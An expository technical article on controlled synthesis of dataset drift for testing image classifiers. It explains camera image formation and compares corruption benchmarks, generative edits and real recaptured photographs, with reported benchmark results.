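# Controlled synthesis of dataset drift for stress-testing image classifiers before deployment

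## How a camera image is made and where dataset drift enters

An image classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a picture. It learns from pictures that people have labelled, and nothing guarantees its accuracy on pictures that look different. Dataset drift is a difference between the images a classifier was trained on and the images it receives in use. Drift often comes from equipment, since a new lamp, lens or sensor, or an update to a camera's software, can alter every picture even if the objects in front of the camera stay the same. Controlled synthesis of dataset drift means producing such changes on purpose, with a software model of how cameras form images, so that developers can measure a classifier's errors before anyone relies on it.

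A classifier that works well on images from one laboratory's microscope can fail on images from another laboratory with a different microscope and camera. In *Benchmarking White Blood Cell Classification Under Domain Shift*, Tsutsui, Su and Wen (2023) trained ResNet50, a widely used neural network, to sort white blood cells into the five main types. They used about 10,000 cell images from one microscope and repeated the training ten times. The network averaged 98.5% accuracy on new images from the same microscope, but only 23.1% on a separate collection made with other equipment and stains, where random guessing among the five types would give 20%.

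Such transfers do not always fail. *CytoDINO* (2025) reports 86.3% accuracy for a model trained on bone-marrow cells and tested, without retraining, on blood cells with a different stain and different imaging hardware. Neutrophils, the most common type, make up 61% of that test set, but the model's accuracy is still well above what it would get by labelling every cell a neutrophil.

### From the lamp to the label

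Light leaves a source, passes through an object or bounces off it, and goes through a lens onto a sensor. Software turns the sensor's readings into a picture, and the classifier turns the picture into a label. The two laboratories can differ at each of these stages.

For example, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) photographed blood smears with a microscope for *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*. Aversa (2024) describes the microscope's parts in *Integration of Physical Prior Knowledge in Machine Learning Imaging Workflows*. Its light source is a halogen lamp with a condenser, a lens that concentrates light on the slide. Replacing the lamp with an LED would send a different mix of wavelengths through the same cell, and a dimmer lamp would send fewer photons.

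The object absorbs and scatters some of the light. Blood cells are nearly transparent, so laboratories stain them, which turns the nucleus purple. Stain recipes vary, so two stains can give the same type of cell different colours.

An objective lens with 40× magnification then forms the image. Every lens spreads the light from a single point into a small pattern called its point spread function (PSF). Aversa reports a PSF of 450 nanometres for this microscope, measured with beads 100 nanometres across. Detail much finer than the PSF is lost. A poorer objective, or the same one slightly out of focus, spreads the light further and blurs the texture of a cell nucleus.

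The sensor is a grid of light-sensitive elements, one per pixel. Each element collects charge in proportion to the photons that reach it during the exposure, and electronics convert the charge into a number. These unprocessed numbers are the raw data. The elements register brightness but not colour, so most cameras cover them with a colour filter mosaic, a sheet of tiny filters that passes only one colour to each pixel. In the common Bayer pattern, half the filters are green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. Oala and colleagues recorded the three colours through separate filters and then discarded readings from each to imitate a Bayer pattern, so the Bayer pattern in this raw dataset is simulated.

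Two exposures of a motionless cell still differ because of noise. Shot noise arises because photons arrive at random, so a pixel that receives N of them on average varies by about √N from one exposure to the next. That is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100. Read noise comes from the electronics that measure the charge, and its size hardly depends on the light. Heat also releases some stray charge, which adds thermal noise. A dim exposure therefore has more noise relative to its signal than a bright one, and brightening it in software amplifies the noise along with the signal.

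The image signal processor (ISP) is the chain of steps that turns raw data into a finished colour image. Oala and colleagues model seven:

1. Black level correction subtracts the sensor's constant offset.
2. Demosaicing fills in the two colours missing at each pixel from the pixels around it.
3. White balance scales the colours so that neutral areas look neutral.
4. Colour correction mixes the three colours to adjust hue and saturation.
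5. Sharpening emphasises edges.
6. Denoising smooths away some of the noise, including what sharpening has just amplified.
7. Gamma correction bends the brightness scale.

Manufacturers choose different algorithms and settings for these steps, so the same raw data can produce many pictures that differ slightly in colour, brightness and blur. The steps also change the noise, which in raw data is independent from pixel to pixel. Demosaicing interpolates two of every three colour values, which spreads each pixel's error to its neighbours, and a typical gamma curve then amplifies the errors in dark areas.

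Last comes the task model, the model under test, which in this case is the blood-cell classifier.

### A definition of drift

A data model is an explicit software model of the steps that turn raw data into the image the task model receives. Write x_RAW for the raw data, Φ_Proc for the data model and Φ_Task for the task model. The finished image v and the predicted label ŷ are then

v = Φ_Proc(x_RAW)

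ŷ = Φ_Task(v)

For a sensor with H rows and W columns, x_RAW is one grid of H × W numbers and v is three such grids, one per colour.

Every image also has a true label y. The joint distribution of images and labels describes how often each combination of picture and label turns up. Call it D_train for the training data and D_use for the data in use. Drift means that

D_train ≠ D_use

Oala and colleagues obtain the inequality by changing only the processing. They keep the raw data and the labels but replace Φ_Proc with another laboratory's Φ′_Proc. This produces new images of the same cells, v′ = Φ′_Proc(x_RAW), with a different distribution. (They write D_t for the original distribution and D_s for the drifted one.) The inequality does not imply harm, because a task model may still label v and v′ identically. A test has to establish whether it does.

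The lamp, lens and sensor act earlier, on x_RAW itself, so describing their drift requires a broader version of the same idea. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes an acquisition shift as a change in the mapping x = f(z), where z is a hidden state of the world and x is its image. For a camera, f includes every step from the lamp to the end of the ISP. Drift in image formation then means that f changes while the joint distribution of z and y stays fixed.

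Other things can also change when a classifier is used at a new site. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes a hypothetical brain-tumour model that is trained on 3-tesla research scans of mostly older patients and then used on 1.5-tesla hospital scans. The difference in image quality is an acquisition shift. The difference in age is a population shift, because age affects the brain and the kinds of tumour found in it. In blood-cell classification, samples from a leukaemia ward contain more immature cells than samples from a check-up clinic, which changes how common each label is. One laboratory may count young "band" neutrophils separately while another counts them with the mature ones, which changes what the labels mean. Controlled drift synthesis covers only changes in f. Strictly speaking, it also excludes staining, because a stain alters the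 object before any light passes through it.

Public datasets seldom maintain these distinctions. *Domain-invariant Representation Learning via Segment Anything Model for Blood Cell Classification* (2024) lists illumination, microscope settings, camera resolution and staining together as the causes of differences between blood-cell collections. The data that Tsutsui and colleagues trained on include a second test set from a different microscope, but 93% of its cells are neutrophils and the rest are lymphocytes, so three of the five cell types are missing. That made it unusable for their purpose, and they chose the other collection, which has different stains. Their 23% therefore cannot be attributed to a camera change alone.

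Scanning one slide on several machines gives cleaner evidence, because the tissue stays the same. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, used such paired scans to train a correction for what they call scanner bias in existing models. Hou and Huang (2026), in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, compared scans from five scanners and found that the scanner changes a model's representation of the same tissue (the list of numbers that encodes it). Their learned correction shortened the average distance between representations by 16.3–38.5%, so most of the gap remained. The result shows that image formation alone can change a model's representation, though a greater distance does not necessarily mean more wrong diagnoses.

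### Physically faithful images

If developers are going to manufacture drifted images, they need some standard for which images count. Oala and colleagues call a test image physically faithful when a specified data model could have produced it from sensor readings. Formally, with 𝒳_RAW as the set of raw readings the measurement can deliver, an image v′ is faithful to Φ′_Proc if

v′ ∈ Φ′_Proc[𝒳_RAW]

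that is, if v′ lies in the range of the data model. Running real raw data through Φ′_Proc satisfies the condition automatically. Adding noise ξ to a finished image v does not, because nothing ensures that v + ξ is the output of any data model at all.

A raw picture of 256 × 256 pixels holds 65,536 readings, while the finished colour picture holds 196,608 values. With the settings fixed, the possible outputs of an ISP like this one therefore form a lower-dimensional set within the space of all colour pictures. Rounding aside, adding independent random noise to every value will almost certainly produce a picture outside that set. The definition does not determine whether this changes any classifier's answer, which has to be tested empirically.

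The definition requires only that a faithful image be possible, however unlikely. A white balance setting that turns every smear bright green gives a faithful image, though no laboratory would keep a microscope in that state. A high error rate on such images is poor grounds for rejecting a classifier. Faithfulness is also relative to the specified data model. If Φ′_Proc misdescribes the second laboratory's camera, its outputs are faithful to that model but not to the real camera. If the raw data come from the first laboratory, they carry the effects of that laboratory's lamp, lens and sensor noise through any later processing.

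### Why held-out accuracy misses these failures

Developers usually judge a classifier by held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled images set aside from training. These images come from the same microscope as the training images, so held-out accuracy estimates performance under D_train. Collecting more of them makes that estimate more precise but doesn't measure performance under D_use. Castro and colleagues add that images in clinical use arrive without true labels, which makes accuracy there difficult or impossible to measure even after failures have begun.

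In Tsutsui and colleagues' experiment, ResNet50 and the older VGG16 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out images from the training microscope, at 98.5% and 98.8%, a difference within the margin of error. On the other collection, VGG16 scored 74.4% and ResNet50 23.1%. The researchers traced the gap to batch normalisation, a component of ResNet50 that rescales the network's internal values using averages from the training images. Adding it to VGG16 left accuracy on the training microscope at 98.7% but cut accuracy on the other collection to 33.7%. Replacing it in ResNet50 with a method that computes the averages separately for each image raised that network's accuracy on the other collection to 73.1%. Relying on the training microscope's averages did not lower accuracy as long as every test image came from that microscope.

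Newer and much larger models have the same problem. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) tested 15 pretrained image models by fitting a simple classifier on top of each with one collection of blood cell images. It measured macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every cell type equal weight. All 15 scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from the same collection, but between 0.386 and 0.704 on a collection from a different scanner. DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell model, fell from first place to tenth. Image size played some part, since DinoBloom-L ranked near the middle when tested at the larger size it was designed for. The models' confidence did not fall in line with their accuracy, and the average gap between the two rose from 0.004 on the held-out images to 0.35 across three outside collections. Scanner, stain and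 site all changed together, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about the effect of cameras in particular. The change in ranking matters more, because a developer choosing among these models by held-out score would have relied on differences of a percentage point or two.

Finding such failures before deployment requires test images from outside D_train, which developers can get in three ways. First, they can alter finished images with post-hoc corruptions, such as noise or blur added in software. *WBCBench 2026* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) did this for a blood-cell competition, blurring, brightening and recolouring images from a single hospital to imitate other scanners and settings. Second, developers can take real photographs with other cameras or under other conditions and keep them as a captured test set. Third, they can use drift synthesis, which changes the settings of an image-formation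 model in a controlled way to generate the pictures that the changed camera would have made. Drift synthesis can change only the parts of image formation that its model covers. Oala and colleagues' data model covers the ISP, so it can swap one laboratory's demosaicing for another's, but it cannot change the lens or the sensor.

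## The case for altering finished images

Most labelled image collections contain only finished pictures, without the raw data and often without a record of the lens, light source or camera software. Developers can still apply post-hoc corruptions to these collections, because a short program can add noise or blur to any image file without a microscope, sensor measurements or a theory of how the camera worked.

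Altering a finished image also preserves its label. A photograph of a toucan with some noise added is still a photograph of a toucan, so nobody has to label it again. The test is also paired, because the classifier receives the same picture with and without the change. If its predictions differ, the change is the reason. Collections of real photographs seldom allow that inference because they usually differ in more than one way. Tsutsui and colleagues' two blood-cell collections, for example, differed in both equipment and stain.

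The method is easy to adapt to other tasks. In *RoboDepth*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2023) applied it to networks that estimate the distance to each part of a scene. They turned 697 road photographs into 62,730 test images by using 18 corruptions at five severities each. For a second set, taken indoors, they left out fog, frost and snow. They tested 42 models and published their code so that others could corrupt other image collections.

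Because the test consists only of files, one team can run it on many models. Tu and colleagues tested 84 versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, under ten types of corruption. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports their finding that a network's design strongly affects its sensitivity to blur. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compared 326 public classifiers on several measures of quality. Few teams could photograph new test scenes for every comparison, and if each team photographed its own, their results would not be comparable.

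### Common Corruptions

The best-known test of this kind is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, made from the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 labels. They wrote programs for 15 corruptions in four groups:

- **Noise:** Gaussian noise, which can appear in low light; shot noise; and impulse noise, the scattered wrong pixels that bit errors can cause.
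- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, which happens when a camera moves quickly towards an object.
- **Weather:** snow, frost on a lens or window, fog, and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation, and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has five severity levels, which gives 75 altered versions of every photograph. The mildest are hard to notice, and the harshest can ruin the picture. Where possible, the programs also vary the effect within a level, so each photograph gets a different fog pattern, for example. The files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

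The quantity of interest is average accuracy under corruption,

E_{c∼C} [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

where f is the classifier, x a picture, y its true label and c a corruption drawn from a set C. An adversarial test, by contrast, searches for the small change that best fools one particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich's corruptions are the same for every classifier, which makes the scores comparable.

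"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" advises against training on its 15 test corruptions, since a model trained on them would look more robust than it is. It provides four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed colour saturation.

Raw error rates are awkward to average, because fog usually hides more of an object than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early neural network that serves as a fixed yardstick. With E_{s,c} as the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s, its corruption error is

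CE_c = (E_{1,c} + … + E_{5,c}) / (E^AlexNet_{1,c} + … + E^AlexNet_{5,c})

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

Here is the calculation for two corruptions, with invented error rates in percent:

| | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier, fog | 20 | 26 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 54 | 200 |
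| AlexNet, fog | 44 | 50 | 54 | 60 | 66 | 70 | 300 |
| New classifier, brightness | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 26 | 28 | 120 |
| AlexNet, brightness | 44 | 45 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 51 | 240 |

The corruption error is 200/300 = 66.7% for fog and 120/240 = 50% for brightness. If these were the only two corruptions, the mCE would be 58.3%.

A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it was already accurate on clean images. The relative corruption error corrects for this by subtracting the clean error at every severity. For fog that gives (200 − 5 × 20)/(300 − 5 × 44) = 100/80 = 125%. The new classifier makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet does, but fog lowers its accuracy more.

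In the first results, from 2019, VGG-19 had a mean corruption error (mCE, where lower is better) of 88.9, ResNet-50 had 76.7 and the much larger ResNeXt-101 had 62.2. ResNet-50's relative score, however, was 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that years of better architectures had raised accuracy in general but had hardly changed robustness itself. A developer who compared only error on clean photographs would have chosen ResNet-50 (23.9%) over DenseNet-121 (25.6%), even though DenseNet-121 was more robust, with a lower mCE (73.4) and a lower relative score (92.8).

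### Scores of current models

Those networks are now outdated, but the benchmark is still in use. Meta's *DINOv3* (2025) compares large pretrained image models by testing them on ImageNet-C. Each model is left unchanged, and a linear classifier is trained on its output for ImageNet photographs. Some of the models are self-supervised, meaning they learned from images without labels or captions, while others learned from images paired with text.

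| Model | Learned from | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Pictures | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| Perception Encoder | Pictures and text | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Pictures and text | 89.1 | 30.0 |
| EVA-CLIP | Pictures and text | 87.9 | 33.0 |
| Franca | Pictures | 84.8 | 40.0 |

Perception Encoder and SigLIP 2 differ by 0.2 points on clean photographs but by 7.3 points on corrupted ones. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv2 on clean photographs but clearly loses to it on corrupted ones. Held-out accuracy would not have revealed these differences, and finding them took no new photographs. The figures come from the developers of the winning model. They also measure progress since 2019 poorly, because the new models take in larger images and were trained on far more data.

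Chatbots that answer questions about pictures need a different version of the test. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) uses 49 corruptions, of which 42 have three severity levels and seven are either on or off, and it replaces AlexNet with its own reference model. Qwen3-VL-30B did best on MMBench, a set of questions about images, with 62.9% of the reference model's error. InternVL3.5-14B did best on a second set, MMMU-Pro, with 85.0%. The 62.9 is close to ResNeXt-101's 62.2 only by coincidence, since the tasks, corruptions and reference models all differ.

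Developers can also tailor the corruptions to a particular use. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) tailored them to six fields, including medical diagnosis and manufacturing, and tested three models that match pictures with text. ALIGN was the most accurate on clean images, but minimal noise brought it close to random guessing at recognising people, while CLIP and SigLIP remained robust. CLIP had the lowest mean corruption error (mCE) in every field, though SigLIP had the better relative score in medicine and manufacturing.

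Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that the distortions in ImageNet-C are now too common in training data. Models train on vast numbers of pictures from the web, many of them blurred or badly compressed, so a good score may show only that a model was trained on the same damage. Scores on the older benchmarks are also levelling off. Their replacement has six distortions designed to be unlike anything in web data. Even on these, the best models match or beat the best human observers.

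How much it matters that models have already trained on the alterations used in a test depends on the test's purpose. A researcher who wants to know whether models can handle unfamiliar images can no longer use the test to measure that. A developer who expects blurred pictures wants a classifier that copes with blur, so earlier training on blur is not a defect. For that developer, a levelled-off score is a nuisance mainly because it no longer distinguishes the candidate classifiers.

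### Changing a picture with a generative model

Generative models can make changes that a blur filter cannot, such as turning noon into dusk or covering the ground around a dog with snow. The usual kind is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a text description, until a picture remains. Some versions edit an existing photograph according to an instruction. The label should stay the same while the lighting, weather or background changes.

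The simplest control is the wording of the instruction. *RoboStressBench* (2026), a test for models that interpret scenes for robots, asks an image editor to add a patch of glare or shadow, or to change the exposure, while preserving the objects and the geometry. When the edit adds clutter, a box drawn on the photograph marks the region that the editor should leave alone. Annotators then check that the result is physically plausible. *HorizonWeaver* (2026) edits driving scenes to show five kinds of weather and four times of day. A vision-language model does much of the checking. It flags images with warped geometry or inconsistent light and, for edits that alter pedestrians or vehicles, also examines enlarged crops.

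An instruction such as "heavy snow" has no dial, though, and the generator may rearrange the whole scene while obeying it. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, addressed both problems. They generated their pictures from scratch with Stable Diffusion 2.0, so even the unshifted pictures are synthetic and the labels come from the prompts. For each combination of label and shift they trained a small set of extra weights, θ_LoRA, to capture the difference between, say, "husky" and "husky in heavy snow". They then added these to the generator's own weights θ in adjustable amounts:

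θ* = θ + s · θ_LoRA

At s = 0 the picture is unshifted, and larger values of s add more snow. The team kept the random starting noise fixed and switched the extra weights off for the first quarter of the steps, when the picture's layout takes shape. As a result, the husky's appearance and position stay much the same as the snow thickens. They did this for 100 ImageNet labels and 14 shifts, including six types of weather (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm) and eight styles such as cartoon or painting. Training the 1,400 sets of weights took about 2,000 GPU hours and generating the pictures took another 350, so this method takes much more computing time than adding blur.

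If s is too large, the husky can disappear. Dünkel and colleagues therefore score every picture in four ways. Two scores use CLIP to compare the picture with text descriptions of the label, one that mentions the shift and one that doesn't. The other two compare the picture with its unshifted version, using image features from CLIP and DINOv2. They discard any picture that fails two of the four checks. On a hand-labelled set, this filter removed 88% of the pictures that no longer showed the right object and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter based only on CLIP's text comparison removed 90% of the bad pictures but also 36% of the good ones. The good pictures it removes are hard cases, such as a husky half hidden by snow, and discarding them makes classifiers look more robust than they are.

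The filtered benchmark has 192,168 images, of which 1% still show the wrong object, according to a user study. These errors matter more at low severity. At s = 1, almost every classifier loses at most two points of accuracy, so label errors could account for a good part of the drop. At s = 2.5, most lose between 5 and 19 points.

The team tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking by accuracy can change with the severity of the shift. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a compact network trained on ImageNet, scored 92% on unshifted pictures and 77% at s = 2.5, averaged over the shifts. A large CLIP model fell from 87% to 82%. Anyone who tested only mild shifts would have preferred ConvNeXt-Tiny.

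### Objections to altered images

Critics of post-hoc corruptions usually object that the corrupted images may not match the output of any real camera. ImageNet-C adds noise to photographs that a camera has already processed, so the noise lacks the patterns that the camera's image signal processor (ISP) would have given it. The severity levels also have no physical units. Level 3 defocus is not tied to a stated lens setting, so a developer cannot look up which level a particular microscope will reach.

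The complaint applies to some of the 15 corruptions more than others. Cameras and websites apply JPEG compression to finished pictures, and the simple program does exactly the same thing. Enlarging a low-resolution picture is similar. The missing physics could matter most for noise and defocus.

Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness by weighting corruptions by how often they occur in the world, but the mean corruption error (mCE) gives all 15 the same weight. Snow, frost and fog make up a fifth of the score, even for a blood-cell classifier, whose images will never contain them. The averaging also affects comparisons between models. In the 2019 results, where lower scores are better, ResNet-18 beat VGG-19 on the average, 84.7 to 88.9, but VGG-19 did better in fog, 75 to 78. Developers can get around this by reading the scores for individual corruptions.

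With generative models, the greater danger is that an edit makes the label wrong. A young "band" neutrophil differs from a mature one mainly in its nucleus, which is a curved band in the young cell and divided into lobes in the mature one. An edit meant only to dim the lamp might add lobes to the nucleus or remove them. The picture would still look like a white blood cell, so a filter that checks for white blood cells would accept it. Dünkel and colleagues measured error rates for huskies, school buses and other everyday things, and the rates may differ for cell types that specialists find hard to tell apart.

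A label can become doubtful even when the generator makes no mistake. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that some classifiers fail abruptly on cartoon-style pictures because they choose "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet label. It is debatable whether that answer is wrong. Simple corruptions can also make labels doubtful. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the harshest level of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object.

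Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, calls an edit a false accept if it changed what the label depends on and the automatic check let it through. He is concerned with training. In a simulation with otherwise noiseless data, a single false accept among 1,000 examples reduced accuracy on the worst-affected group of cases to zero. In testing, each false accept spoils one result, by penalising a right answer or rewarding a wrong one. His safeguard is useful in both settings. People label a random sample of the accepted edits, and the developer calculates an upper limit on the false-accept rate for each type of edit and drops any type whose limit is too high. If an audit of 300 edits finds no false accepts, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Auditors must be able to see the relevant feature, which for blood cells means hiring specialists.

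Auditing the labels cannot establish what caused a failure, because generators learn associations from their training pictures, and adding snow may also change other parts of a picture. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended shift. Generated pictures also differ from photographs before any shift. ResNet-50 recognised only 68% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made from ordinary prompts, and 74% after the team tuned the prompts to resemble ImageNet. Comparing each shifted picture with its unshifted version removes some, but perhaps not all, of this effect.

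### When an unrealistic test is still useful

Defenders of altered images can accept much of this and still recommend them. If a person easily recognises a face through odd-looking noise and a classifier does not, the classifier depends on detail that the task does not require. That is worth knowing before deployment, even if no camera makes such noise. ALIGN's collapse under minimal noise is an example. Li and colleagues deliberately make their distortions unnatural, because natural ones would probably already be in the training data. A developer can use such tests as a cheap first screen, then use real cameras or detailed simulation to investigate the weaknesses they reveal. A classifier that passes the screen may still fail on a real camera, since the screen covers only the changes that somebody thought to program.

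Choosing between models requires even less realism, because the developer only needs the better model to score higher, even if the scores themselves are wrong. If artificial noise is harsher than a real sensor's but lowers every candidate's score by a similar amount, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can be wrong if one candidate is unusually sensitive to a feature that only the artificial noise has. A comparison with data models can test whether this happens often enough to change a developer's choice.

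Corruption tests can also rank the same models in more than one order. Dünkel and colleagues applied ImageNet-C's contrast change at seven strengths and found that the ranking of models depended on the strength. In *VLM-RobustBench*, models rank differently by mCE than by how much they lose relative to the benefit they get from the picture. So a developer who relies on corruption scores should choose the corruptions, severities and measure in advance, according to the intended use. For a blood-cell classifier, the scores for noise, defocus, brightness, contrast and compression are better guides than the overall mCE.

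## The case for testing on real photographs

Unlike a software corruption, a photograph taken with a second camera shows all of that camera's effects on the image, including those nobody has described. If a laboratory wants to know whether its blood-cell classifier will work with a new microscope, it can photograph a few hundred labelled slides under that microscope and count the classifier's errors, without modelling the lamp, lens or sensor.

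Real photographs have their clearest advantage where capture destroys information. If a bright patch on a cell saturates the sensor, the raw data hold only the maximum value there, and the texture is lost. A shorter exposure would have recorded the texture, but a program that darkens the finished picture only turns the white patch grey.

Another reason to prefer real devices is that outsiders seldom know exactly how camera software works. Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020), in *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, ran the same classifiers on several phone models and found that 14–17% of images received different labels on different phones. Differences in compression and the phones' image signal processors accounted for much of the disagreement. Anyone who has the phones can measure that effect without knowing what the software does. Developers also need real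 photographs to check whether failures found in simulation occur in practice.

### Photographs from different sites

The cheapest captured test set reuses photographs that other people have already taken. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets that record where each example came from, such as the hospital, the camera or the country. Some of the ten hold text or molecules, but most hold images. If P_d is the joint distribution of images and labels at site d, the training data follow a mixture

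D_train = Σ_d q_d P_d

where q_d is the share of the data from site d. In the datasets that matter most here, the test images come only from sites whose share was zero, so the model has never seen them.

One dataset contains 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take a picture when an animal passes. A network trained on some of the cameras had a macro-F1 of 0.47 on new photographs from those cameras and 0.31 on photographs from other cameras. Another dataset contains image patches of lymph-node tissue from five hospitals. Accuracy at spotting tumours was 93.2% on images from the training hospitals and 70.3% on images from a new one, where it had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeated training runs.

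These failures occur under conditions that users meet, and no corruption benchmark can guarantee that of the failures it finds. Koh and colleagues also cite earlier research in which robustness to corruptions did not carry over to other changes in the data. Some models withstood blur and noise but not a change of dataset, and one training method that helped on a standard image collection consistently hurt performance on satellite images.

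Testing on real photographs gives developers less control over what changes between images. Camera traps differ in lighting, colour, angle, background, vegetation and the mix of animals that walk past, and all of these change together. The hospitals differ in patients, staining and scanning. Earlier work suggests that staining, which falls outside image formation, matters most in data of this kind. The conditions are also fixed once the collection is finished. If a customer is about to replace a halogen lamp with an LED, the developer cannot get images of the same cells under the new lamp from the archive.

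Even the size of a drop is hard to interpret. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded ears are harder to count, so a model may do badly in a new country because the task is harder. To control for this, Koh and colleagues trained a second wheat detector with some images from the test countries mixed in and ran both detectors on the same kind of test image. The second reached 63.3% and the original 49.6%, and this gap is better evidence of harm from drift than the raw drop. The tissue and camera-trap comparisons lack this control. *WILDS* also includes only datasets where standard models lost a lot of accuracy. It left out a collection of driving scenes from different locations because performance hardly fell, so its drops are weak evidence of how often a change of site does damage.

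### Photographing the same picture again

Laboratories can regain control by changing only the equipment, as in the paired tissue scans described earlier. *SCORPION* (2025) is a public benchmark of this kind, with 480 small regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. Glass slides suit this method because they stay still and last for years. It is harder to photograph a deer repeatedly under the same conditions, and few teams could gather 200 kinds of object in a studio.

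Controlled recapture avoids the problem by photographing existing photographs. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) took 2,000 labelled pictures from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-label subset of ImageNet, and showed them one at a time on a large screen in a darkroom. A camera photographed each picture many times, and software cropped out everything around it. Each new photograph keeps the label of its source picture, as with post-hoc corruptions, but the change comes from a real lens and sensor.

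To build ImageNet-ES, a dataset of 202,000 photographs, the team varied the room lights (on or off) and three camera settings: shutter speed (how long the sensor collects light), aperture (the width of the lens opening) and ISO (how strongly the camera amplifies the signal). For the test half of the dataset, the team used three values of each camera setting, which gave 27 manual combinations, and added five shots with auto exposure, in which the camera adjusts the settings automatically. The tuning half used 64 combinations.

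The brightest of the 27 combinations would produce an image about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest if the sensor never saturated. Some of the photographs are therefore so close to black or white that no classifier could recognize what they show.

Auto exposure did surprisingly badly. ResNet-50 recognised 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of the auto-exposed photographs. With the best manual setting, it recognised 80.1%. DINOv2-g, a much larger network, scored 94.7% on the originals, 84.3% with auto exposure and 94.2% with the best manual setting. EfficientNet-B0, a small network, scored 83.8% with its best setting, higher than the 79.1% that OpenCLIP-h scored on auto-exposed photographs with about 120 times as many parameters. Some of the photographs that worked best looked washed out to people. Baek and colleagues concluded that research had concentrated too much on improving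 models and too little on taking better pictures for them. Other groups have extended this idea to designing cameras and classifiers together.

Results on the real photographs also differed from those on the corruption benchmark. When the team fine-tuned ResNet-50 on heavily distorted training pictures, its accuracy rose from 51.7% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C but fell from 50.4% to 49.1% on ImageNet-ES. The drop is small and concerns one network, but a gain of nearly six points on artificial corruptions brought no gain with a real camera. Another version of ResNet-50, trained with similar distortions and on far more data, scored 11.2 points higher than the plain version on ImageNet-ES, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of the distortions from that of the extra data.

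A screen is an odd subject, though, because it makes its own light. Under auto exposure, switching the room lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 points in the four models the team compared. A picture on a screen is also flat and casts no shadows. Baek and colleagues acknowledged these limits and suggested printed photographs or real objects instead.

### Printed pictures and Lens

The same researcher led the team that built the printed version, described in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025). They printed 1,000 of the pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and mounted them 28 centimetres from the camera. They photographed each picture under six lighting conditions, using the same 27 manual combinations and five auto-exposed shots, for a total of 192,000 photographs. They used the dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, to test Lens, their method for choosing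 the exposure.

Lens leaves the classifier alone and changes the photograph. The camera takes the same scene s with each available setting p, and the classifier M processes all the photographs x_{s,p}. Lens keeps the one on which the classifier is most confident:

p̂ = argmax_p Q(x_{s,p}; M)

Here Q is the highest probability the classifier gives to any label. The method needs no labels or retraining, and it can select different settings for different classifiers on the same scene.

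Taking all 27 photographs requires 2.41 seconds. Using only 18 combinations with fast shutter speeds reduces this to 0.16 seconds, but it also lowered EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on the printed pictures from 39.6% to 31.4%.

Averaged over 12 model configurations, which together scored 90.7% on the original pictures, the results were:

| How the exposure was chosen | Screen: accuracy (%) | Prints: accuracy (%) |
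|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8 | 34.2 |
| At random from the 27 | 65.6 | 21.4 |
| Best single setting, picked afterwards | 73.4 | 58.3 |
| Lens | 85.6 | 59.8 |
| Best setting for each picture and model, picked afterwards | 95.4 | 77.3 |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets, but a sensible fixed camera setting could have achieved much of that gain. On the prints, one fixed setting for every picture, lamp and model came within 1.5 points of Lens. On the screen, the fixed setting in the table did worse, but it had to be a compromise between screen and prints. The setting that suited ResNet-50 on the screen alone gave 80.1% in the 2024 experiments, against 78.6% for Lens. Even random settings beat auto exposure on the screen, so auto exposure seems to have worked poorly in that darkroom.

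Lens also depends on the classifier's confidence being a good guide to whether it is right. If a classifier labels a dark photograph of a husky a wolf with 90% confidence, and a well-exposed one a husky with 70%, Lens keeps the dark photograph. Baek and colleagues name overconfidence as a limitation and say it is why Lens falls short of the best choice for each picture.

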